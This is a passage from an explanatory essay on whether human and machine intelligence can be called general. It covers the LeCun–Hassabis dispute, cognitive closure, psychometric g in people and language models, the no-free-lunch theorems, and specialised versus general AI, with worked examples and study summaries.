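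*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the subject of a problem also affects how well language models reason. Its tests include Wason's puzzle. Language models have no evolutionary history of trading favours, so such an effect does not require an evolved mechanism. But they learn from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the human pattern from it.

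Cosmides and Tooby say they have tested every well-specified rival explanation and that none accounts for all their results. The review by Ragni and colleagues cannot settle this, because its 64% figure combines social exchanges with other rules about conduct. But even if humans have a mechanism for detecting cheats, it doesn't follow that human intelligence is narrow. The mechanism doesn't prevent anyone from learning to solve the abstract puzzle, and most readers can follow the solution once they see it.

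Not all evolutionary psychologists regard specialisation as a limit. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, argue that specialised strategies greatly increased humans' power to solve problems that recurred in ancestral life. In another chapter, Cosmides and Tooby discuss adaptations that help a mind with many modules handle temporary, local information. A mind made of special-purpose parts could therefore be quite general as a whole.

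### Hassabis and the Turing machine

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that the brain is general. According to The Decoder, he granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from, but said that a general system has an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines".

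A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation whose instructions are on the tape. Turing based the idea on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a patient person with unlimited paper could carry out any computation by hand.

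This supports Hassabis only in part, because following instructions is much easier than discovering them. A laptop is also an approximate universal Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent without the right program. To show that brains are general learners, Hassabis needs evidence that they can find good methods for many kinds of problem, and that evidence has to come from what people have learned to do.

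Goldfeder and colleagues answer him differently, denying that they have confused the two terms and saying that humans have neither general nor universal intelligence. They consider it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing-complete (able to perform any computation if time and memory are unlimited). Even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In chess, for example, a person who examined one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than 11 days to match one second of work by a program that examined a million positions a second.

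This is a good answer to the claim that brains could learn anything in principle. But people rarely rely only on their own memory and time. Writing extends their memory, and computers do the 11 days of work in a second. Every AI system also handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems, so the answer leaves open whether the range of problems people can handle is wide or narrow by a more useful standard.

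Hassabis has better evidence in the history of science and technology. He answered LeCun's chess example by saying it is amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Alphabetic writing and Arabic numerals are another example. Cosmides and Tooby list them, for a different purpose, among the inventions that arose in one or a few places and then spread. They are far too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for reading or long division, but most children can learn both.

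This record of successes rules out the strongest form of species narrowness, the view that people can master only the kinds of task their ancestors faced. It is less informative about how far human ability extends, because it includes only problems that people noticed and solved. It would look impressive even if humans had missed most of the interesting problems in the universe.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns the word "general". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk from February 2025 in which LeCun rejected the term AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized". In the same talk he said machines need to learn how the world works, remember, plan and reason. Hassabis could accept all of this. Neither man thinks human limits will prevent people from building machines that match human intelligence.

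### Can people understand anything that has an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. He compares minds to computers. An old laptop is slower than a new one and has less memory, but it could run the same programs if it had enough time and storage. If an alien understood something that no human did, the obstacle might be speed or memory, and people could overcome it with better tools. Any other obstacle, he argues, would mean that part of the world was closed to reason, and believing that amounts to believing in the supernatural.

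The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that some things are beyond human understanding for natural reasons. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) introduced his idea of cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is. McGinn's main example for humans is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection, which does not reveal neurons, and the brain through observation, which does not reveal experience. He argued that no concept formed in either way could connect the two, although a different kind of mind might find the connection simple.

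McGinn's example exposes a gap in Deutsch's argument. Electrons are not supernatural just because monkeys cannot understand them, and the same would be true of something that humans could not understand. The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly argued that since dogs smell odours that people cannot, we should not be surprised if there are "thoughts we cannot think".

Deutsch's defenders can reply that humans differ from monkeys in kind. A simple pocket calculator cannot run a chess program however long it has, while any programmable computer with enough memory can. Beyond that threshold, more power makes a computer faster but does not add new kinds of computation. If minds have a similar threshold, monkeys may be below it and humans above it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys cannot understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people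 understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This weakens the analogy, though people may still be unable to answer some questions they can ask.

The answer depends on whether understanding always improves with more time and memory, as computation does. The four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match, gives some reason for doubt. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. A patient enough person could check every case too, but many mathematicians complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true. Deutsch could reply that someone will find a better explanation, but nobody knows whether that is true in every such case.

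Cognitive closure would limit what people can explain more than what they can make. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. If McGinn is right about consciousness, people may never understand how brains produce it, but it doesn't follow that they can't build a machine that is good at many tasks.

### How to look for a blind spot

Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". The human eye has a literal blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, because that spot has no light-sensitive cells. People don't notice it because the brain fills in the gap. The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered it in the 1660s, and anyone can find it with one eye closed and two marks on a sheet of paper. A gap can therefore go unnoticed but may still be easy to find with the right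 test.

There is plenty of evidence that people are bad at many tasks. Any task at which an animal or a machine succeeds and trained people fail is an example. Yampolskiy suggests another method: estimate how fast an average person learns and show that even 120 years would not be enough to master the task. Being able to name such a weakness is not evidence against it, since people who know they cannot picture a four-dimensional object still cannot picture one.

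People have thought of and described many tasks they are bad at or cannot do, such as chess at computer level, echolocation, scrambled vision and seeing in four dimensions. This counts against the claim that people cannot conceive of tasks outside their range. In several cases they have also found a way round the weakness. Nobody can see in four dimensions, but people can calculate the distance between two points there by adding one more term to the familiar formula, which gives √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²). Yampolskiy cites Chollet's example of people looking for the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. They do worse than if they always went to the farthest remaining point, but they can state that simple rule and use it.

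LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve has the same weakness. Even if the visual cortex never adapted to the scrambling, people could still work out how to undo it. An engineer could show the eye a series of known images, record which fibres respond, and write a program to put the signals back in order.

Evidence of problems that nobody can conceive of is much harder to find. Long failure to solve a problem is not enough, because mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded. The evidence would be more convincing if a machine predicted something far better than any human theory did, and generations of scientists failed to understand how, even with the machine's help. It would be stronger still if other machines could learn the theory from the first. In 2019 LeCun suggested that such a theory might be found in the motion of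 gas molecules. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and treat this motion as random, but he thought it might contain strong structure that humans "are just not wired to perceive".

The software that predicts age and smoking status from retinal photographs is a milder case. It detected a pattern that eye specialists had not known about, but its developers then found that it relied largely on the blood vessels for these two predictions. Humans had missed a real pattern, but could begin to understand it once the software had detected it.

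The blind-spot argument risks being impossible to refute if both the weaknesses people discover and their failure to discover others count as evidence for it. A testable version would predict that machines searching with little human guidance will keep finding useful patterns that people cannot explain even after long study. If people can usually explain such patterns afterwards, the prediction fails.

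Human intelligence probably still has weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Until the late 1930s, no one knew that bats navigate by sounds too high for humans to hear, and that was probably not the last discovery of its kind. Developers can test an AI system for a weakness they know about, even one they cannot overcome themselves, but they cannot deliberately test for a kind of problem nobody has thought of. A system could therefore be bad at such problems, or remarkably good at them, without its developers finding out.

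## Is there a measurable general ability in people or in machines?

Psychologists can't test people on problems that no one has thought of, but on the many mental tests they have given, people who score well on one kind tend to score well on the rest. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics and mathematics with their ability to tell musical notes apart. Even these scores tended to rise and fall together, and he proposed that one general ability, now called *g*, contributes to all of them.

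If Spearman was right, people have different amounts of general intelligence, and Alison Gopnik is wrong to say that there is no such thing. But inferring a general ability from correlated scores takes several steps, and some of them are open to dispute.

### How a general factor comes out of test scores

Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, which means picturing an object from another angle. The researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores match perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With invented figures, the result might be:

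| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. Larger weights would always give more variance, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

The sum of the three scores has a variance of 6.0, the total of all nine entries in the table. Equal weights whose squares add up to 1 are each 1/√3, and they reduce the variance to a third of that, or 2.0. The best possible weights, about 0.61 for vocabulary, 0.58 for arithmetic and 0.54 for rotation, raise it only to 2.004. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.004/3, or about 67%. A person's score on it is very nearly proportional to their average on the three tests.

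This percentage depends partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r*, the first component accounts for at least (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance, and usually not much more. With an average correlation of 0.5, that is 67% for three tests and 54% for twelve. Even three unrelated tests would give 33%, so a high percentage from a few tests is less impressive than it looks. Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, a related method that excludes variance a test does not share with the others and therefore tends to give lower percentages.

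In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) says the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. He also cites evidence that general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so it matters little which broad set a person takes. The factor predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

The evidence for *g* is compatible with the failure of brain training, where practice at one task did almost nothing for unlike ones. *g* describes how people differ from one another, while training studies test whether practice changes a given person. Scores on different tasks can be correlated across people even if practice at one does not improve the others, just as arm and leg length are correlated even though stretching the arms would not lengthen the legs.

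### Three explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. On either view, scores on different tests correlate because they all depend on the same thing.

Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 25 processes in common. If every process counts equally, the two tests' scores will correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. Three such tests would give a first component that explains about 67% of the variance, as in the example above, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

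Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific account in 2016, in which tests of different abilities overlap mainly in processes that control attention and hold information in mind. A weakness in one of these processes can lower a person's scores on many tests, even if their more specialised skills are good.

Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that skills help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book, and solving word problems is also practice at reading. The two skills could therefore be unrelated in early childhood and strongly correlated by adulthood.

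The correlations cannot settle which account is right, because every account predicts positive correlations between scores. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Few people dispute the pattern, but it may be like a cost-of-living index, which summarises thousands of prices without causing any of them to rise.

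If *g* is a single mechanism, developers of a general intelligence might have to discover it, and they may be too limited to do so. If Thomson is right, a machine could become general by acquiring many overlapping parts, and if van der Maas is right, it could do so by learning many skills that support one another. In either case, developers would not have to find a central mechanism or design generality itself. None of the three explanations makes general intelligence impossible.

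### The same analysis on AI models

Researchers can treat AI models as test-takers and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) as the tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had 591 left after removing near-copies. The 12 tests included school mathematics, medical knowledge, law and ethics, and questions about historical texts.

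All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. Correlations between tests given to people typically average 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac put the human figure at 40 to 50%. They used a form of factor analysis, and the first principal component of the same scores would account for at least 75%.

Part of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Some of the benchmarks have more than a thousand questions, and models do not get tired, so chance affects their scores much less than people's. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The set of benchmarks was also fairly narrow, with no tests of spatial ability. Verbal tests for people correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, which is closer to the figure for models.

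Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to form four groups taken from a theory of human abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. A later definition of AGI builds on the same theory. Their four-group model failed, and besides the general factor they found only one smaller factor, which combined reading with knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" instead of AGI, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or mostly acquired expertise.

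More recent models also have a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark was closely related to this factor, including those for hard science questions, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions.

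Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then took four of the benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, and analysed each period separately:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
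|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, most companies took the same approach, using larger networks and more data, and their models improved at everything together. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

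The 64% comes from only four models, so a single unusual one could change it a lot. Krakauer's check for chance results, which compares the real scores with randomly shuffled ones, does not work with four models and four benchmarks, and he presents the figure as descriptive. The figure may also have a simpler explanation. Leading models were by then close to the maximum score on school mathematics, and when nearly all models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Correlations would then fall even if the models were as general as before.

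A smaller decline has better support. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. The check for chance results confirmed that each period had a general factor, but it did not test whether that factor had weakened, and seven models are still very few.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities, but his method produces negative correlations even if there are none. He removed the general factor from the five scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain in one ability partly by losing in another, which would fit Gopnik's view that some abilities are in tension. But once the general factor is removed, a model that does better than its overall level on one benchmark must do worse than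 that level on some other. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the average correlation should be near −0.25 even without trade-offs.

Competition mathematics still correlated positively with hard science questions, and school mathematics with programming. This suggests at least two broad groups of skills underneath the general factor.

### Why models might improve at everything together

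In a group of children aged four to fourteen, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. AI models released over several years pose the same problem, since newer ones are better at nearly everything. If a company improved its model's mathematics, programming and science by three unrelated methods in the same year, all three scores would rise together and look like one ability. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore explain some of the general factor but not most of it.

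Larger models also tend to score higher across tasks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48 and the largest component shrank by about a fifth.

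Kearns goes further, arguing that the dominant factor in such studies is mainly a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a version that left size out and changed only the assumed curve between ability and score produced almost the same split, so size cannot be the reason for it. The number of factors seems to depend on fairly technical choices, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that models have exactly one general ability, or exactly two.

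Whether size should count against a general ability is also debatable. A bigger network may make a model better at many tasks, whereas bigger feet don't improve a child's vocabulary. If network size does have this effect, it is one of the causes of general ability in models.

A strong general factor in language models could also reflect the breadth of the internet more than any general method of solving problems. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of this text will know more law, history and programming. This resembles Thomson's account, with documents in place of mental processes.

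Finally, people choose the benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) argues that no set of questions, however large, can be proved to represent all of a trait like intelligence, because intelligence can appear in infinitely many situations. Companies also work to improve their scores on the popular benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues see their 75% factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

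They also gave ten models, mostly from 2025, some tests from neuropsychology, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which item completes a three-by-three grid. Psychologists consider it one of the best measures of reasoning in people. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 28% of the picture puzzles, while people average 81%. On a version made of letters, digits and symbols, GPT-5 scored 54% in a multiple-choice format, and nine human volunteers averaged 43%.

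A correlation based on ten models is imprecise, but a set of benchmarks with more pictures might well have produced a weaker general factor.

### Generality apart from ability

The general factor is just as strong when people or models are much better at some things than others, as long as they are all uneven in the same way. The factor is based on correlations, which compare test-takers with one another and are unaffected by the group's average scores. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average score was 72% on a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues and only 18% on school mathematics problems, yet scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.58.

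A group of weak systems can have a strong general factor, because the factor describes a pattern of differences within a group and can appear at any level of ability. Most arguments about AGI, however, are about a single system that can do a great deal.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a measure of generality that applies to a single agent without comparing it with others. Because any agent with limited resources has limited capability, they define generality as succeeding at all sorts of tasks up to some level of difficulty. They measure it by how an agent's success is distributed over easier and harder tasks, and treat capability as a separate quantity.

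Imagine 20 tasks, one at each of five levels of difficulty in medicine, law, mathematics and cookery. Agent A solves everything up to level 3 and nothing harder. Agent B solves every task in medicine and law, but only the easiest one in mathematics and in cookery. The number of tasks solved at each level is:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
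| Agent B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Both agents solve 60% of the tasks, so they have the same average score. A is more general because the difficulty of a task is enough to predict whether A will solve it, while predicting B's success also requires knowing the field. B is more useful to a hospital or a law firm, and A would make a better assistant for someone with many small problems. A third agent that solved only the four easiest tasks would be as general as A but much less capable.

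This way of measuring generality avoids the standard LeCun set in his optic nerve argument, which no finite system could meet. A finite agent can be fully general up to a given difficulty. How general humans are then depends on how difficult tasks can get before people's success starts to vary with the kind of task.

The answer still depends on who sets the scale and picks the tasks. If difficulty means difficulty for people, humans will look general almost by definition, and a machine good at chess but clumsy at walking will look erratic. But if difficulty means the amount of computation a task needs, Moravec's paradox suggests that humans will look erratic too. The choice of fields also matters, since agent B would have a perfect record without the mathematics and cookery tasks. Because of such unevenness, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to ranking humans and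 machines on a single scale of intelligence.

The general factor in people is therefore weak evidence against the view that humans are narrow as a species. Correlations require differences in scores, and a task that everyone fails, such as hearing a bat's call, produces none. Human test scores would correlate just as strongly if people could solve only a minute fraction of all possible problems. But the factor is evidence that "general intelligence" refers to something, since it describes a real and useful regularity in how people perform, whatever its cause.

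These correlations are useful to developers because results on some tasks help predict results on others. Kearns tested this by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and using the other 18 to predict how the best-scoring models would do on it. For every task, these predictions were more accurate than predictions from model size alone. Developers can therefore learn something about a system's breadth without testing it on everything, but how much they learn depends on which tasks they choose. For example, predictions of the ten models' results on Raven's picture puzzles from their standard benchmark scores would have been little better than guesses.

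## Must a general learner be worse than specialised ones?

Agents A and B, the imaginary generalist and specialist, solved the same number of tasks because weakness in other fields offset B's strength in medicine and law. Some critics of AGI think every real system faces a trade-off like this, so a machine built to do everything must perform worse than machines that each do one thing. They rely partly on mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems and partly on experience with AI.

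### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert published the first of these theorems, about learning from examples, in 1996. In 1997 he and William Macready published another about search, which means looking for the best option among many, such as the shortest delivery route. In both cases, all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

The smallest useful example has three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. One learner repeats the last label it saw, and another gives the opposite. There are eight functions, or ways to label all three inputs:

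| Labels | "Repeat the last label" | "Say the opposite" | Non-decreasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong | yes |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. No rule can do better, because any two labels fit two functions, one that continues with 0 and one that continues with 1, and any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same reasoning works for a million inputs. The theorem counts only inputs whose labels the learner has not seen, since any learner could memorise the rest.

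Now suppose that the inputs are three temperatures in rising order and the label is 1 if ice melts at that temperature. The labels can never go from 1 back to 0, which leaves the four non-decreasing functions, 000, 001, 011 and 111. "Repeat the last label" predicts the third label correctly for three of them, and "say the opposite" for only one. No learner could beat three out of four, because after two 0s the next label could be either. On the four functions this example excludes, the scores are reversed.

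The rule "repeat the last label" has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others. Its bias is towards things staying the same, which suits melting ice but would be useless for predicting a light that flashes on and off.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a general formula for a method's expected score. It is the sum of the method's scores on every function, each multiplied by that function's probability. In the table, "repeat the last label" scores 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 from top to bottom. If every function has a probability of 1/8, its expected score is 1/2. If each non-decreasing function has a probability of 1/4 and the others have a probability of 0, its expected score is 3/4. How good a learner is therefore depends on how well it matches the problems it will meet.

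The no-free-lunch theorems apply to specialised learners as much as to general ones, although *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite them as proof that there is no general-purpose algorithm. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes a general-purpose classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) as one that performs moderately on all kinds of problem, with the same average as every other classifier. That average is fixed over all possible problems, but a learner's failures can fall on problems that nobody will ever meet. If only non-decreasing functions occur, for example, three of the four functions on which "repeat the last label" fails never arise.

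### Why one learner can serve many fields

In his optic nerve argument, LeCun counted an enormous number of possible tasks, almost all of them without any pattern. An average that gives every possible problem equal weight consists almost entirely of such tasks, but real problems are very different. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measured the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Nobody can calculate this length exactly in general, but any method of compressing the data gives an upper limit on it.

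A trained classifier can be used to compress labels. Suppose 10,000 cases each have a yes-or-no label, so a plain list takes 10,000 bits. If a classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 90%, each label takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and all of them take about 1,520 bits. If the classifier fits into 5,000 bits, the total is about 6,520. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of image collections, and of most of the data tables they tried, to well below the length of a plain list.

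Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether a learner designed for one field would work in others. Convolutional networks are designed for images, and their design, like that of the visual cortex, relies on neighbouring points being related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as clicks on adverts and delayed flights, and arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, though neighbouring numbers had no special connection. Convolutional networks trained on these tables still learned, and most of their accuracy on new cases could be guaranteed mathematically from how simple the trained networks were.

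Language models also showed a bias toward simplicity. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to number sequences that short formulas could produce, and larger versions of it did so more strongly. Even untrained networks with random settings had this bias.

Human narrowness would be a serious obstacle if every field needed its own inductive bias, because developers would have to understand each field well enough to supply one. But if a preference for simple explanations works in many fields, developers can supply it once. The history of machine learning fits the second possibility. Researchers used to design features for images by hand and build separate models for language, but the transformer, a type of network first used for translation, now handles text, images and sound.

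Specialists in machine learning used to choose a restrictive model when data was scarce and a flexible one when it was plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues show that a flexible model with a penalty for complexity can do well in both situations. A program can also choose a model itself by testing many on data it has set aside and keeping the best.

### What the theorems still imply

Wolpert does not think that a structured world is enough to escape his theorems. Arguments that real problems are not all equally likely, he writes, "do not, by themselves, establish anything whatsoever" about which search method to use. The structure also has to suit the method. A world containing only the functions 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 would be highly structured, but the rule "repeat the last label" would always be wrong.

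*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that some methods beat others if simpler problems carry more weight. It calls this bias towards simplicity universal because the bias favours no class of structured problems over another. However, the algorithms with the best guarantees would need unlimited computing time. Wolpert replies that such proofs assume a particular distribution of problems and then derive the advantage from it. He is right, but everyone who learns from experience makes some such assumption.

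Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on held-back data. The first then uses the method that did best, and the second uses the one that did worst. On average over all possible problems, the second scientist does just as well as the first. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine any scientist preferring the second approach, and says nobody disputes the assumption behind the first. So the theorems give no more reason to doubt a general AI system than to doubt a specialised one, or science.

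They do rule out a learner without any bias, which is a problem for Roitblat's demand that a general intelligence eliminate its dependence on human choices. A machine could replace the representations its designers gave it with better ones, but it would need some preference to decide which were better. That preference would come from its designers, or from earlier learning that relied on their choices. Human brains depend on evolution in a similar way, so if general intelligence required freedom from every inherited bias, people would not have it.

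The theorems also leave some doubt about unfamiliar problems. All the data that Goldblum and colleagues tested came from subjects people had thought worth recording. Problems that nobody has noticed may have less structure, or a kind of structure that current networks are bad at finding.

### The 2026 case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They add that any real system has limited energy, and if it divides an amount *E* equally among *n* tasks, each gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. This is a good argument against universal intelligence, but most definitions of AGI cover a limited range of tasks, so *E*/*n* does not approach zero for them.

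The division also assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another. Suppose that each of 100 tasks takes 10 units of training, and that 5 of those units teach a skill all the tasks need, such as reading. A hundred separate specialists would need 1,000 units in total. One system that learned all 100 tasks, but learned to read only once, would need 5 + (100 × 5), or 505.

Goldfeder and colleagues also draw on biology. An organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The comparison holds only in part, because a computer can switch programs in seconds, far faster than an organism can change its traits. They also cite planning, because the worst cases of general planning problems take far too much computation to solve. But delivery companies plan routes every day, using methods that work well on the kinds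 of route they need. A general system could use those methods too, if it recognised the kind of problem it faced.

Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold made large gains in accuracy with a design and training data chosen for this one task. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds proteins should be different from the AI that folds laundry. They think a system that did both would probably be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization".

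Many large models do have specialised parts, which are smaller networks called experts. A routing mechanism activates only a few of them for each word or part of a word. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an acknowledgement that one set of shared parameters cannot do everything well. Routing also serves the simpler purpose of adding parameters without increasing the computation for every word. The experts need not specialise by subject. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious difference between the experts that handled biology and those that handled philosophy.

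The exception for internal specialisation also greatly weakens the argument. A system that contains a protein expert and a laundry expert, and selects the right one for each task, can do both. It would be general in the sense that matters for AGI, just as a mind made of special-purpose modules could be.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which take advantage of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but think a system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Their case for specialisation therefore does not support the idea that developers' own narrowness will limit machines.

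### When tasks interfere and when they help

Experiments can partly settle whether a system loses anything by learning several tasks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. If two tasks share a parameter that works best at 1 for one task and at 3 for the other, a compromise of 2 suits neither. Researchers call it negative transfer when learning one task makes a system worse at another. A network with enough parameters can avoid the problem by using different parameters for each task, provided it can tell the tasks apart.

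Two experiments by overlapping teams had opposite results, although both began with Qwen3.5-9B, a general nine-billion-parameter language model. In the later one, *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to work with proteins and connected it to specialised networks that help it predict their shapes. Three quarters of the language training was protein tasks, and the rest was general text and reasoning. The model's score on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, a loss of about 25 questions. Cutting the share of general material to 15% lowered the score by another five points without making the model better at predicting protein shapes.

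Some of this loss is probably due to forgetting, because Qwen had learned the general subjects first. A system trained on everything together from the start might lose less.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier experiment in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* They turned the known shapes of 1,000 proteins into 12,000 questions, such as whether two places on the chain touch. They trained Qwen on these questions and on the shapes themselves, then gave it ten tests of other kinds of reasoning, including spatial puzzles and chemistry questions. Its score improved on all ten, and its average rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. The largest gain, nearly seven points, was on hard puzzles about networks of points and links.

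Studies of brain training in people found no far transfer once they used active control groups, so the similar controls in this experiment matter. Training on questions with answers computed from random arrangements of points raised the average by only 0.9 points, and training with shuffled answers lowered it by 0.3. The model therefore seems to have learned something useful elsewhere from the correct protein answers. But with training on the questions alone, smaller versions of Qwen gained more than the nine-billion-parameter version, and Google's Gemma gained nothing.

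The experiment that improved general reasoning left Qwen's original parameters unchanged and trained about 43 million new ones. The Calpha project changed all nine billion original parameters and trained for much longer. These differences might explain the opposite results, but the experiments also used different training material and different tests.

### A general model designs proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI tested general models in the field that Goldfeder and colleagues had chosen as their example. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Design is roughly the reverse of AlphaFold's task, which is to predict the shape of a given chain. The designer chooses a shape for some purpose and looks for a chain that will fold into it.

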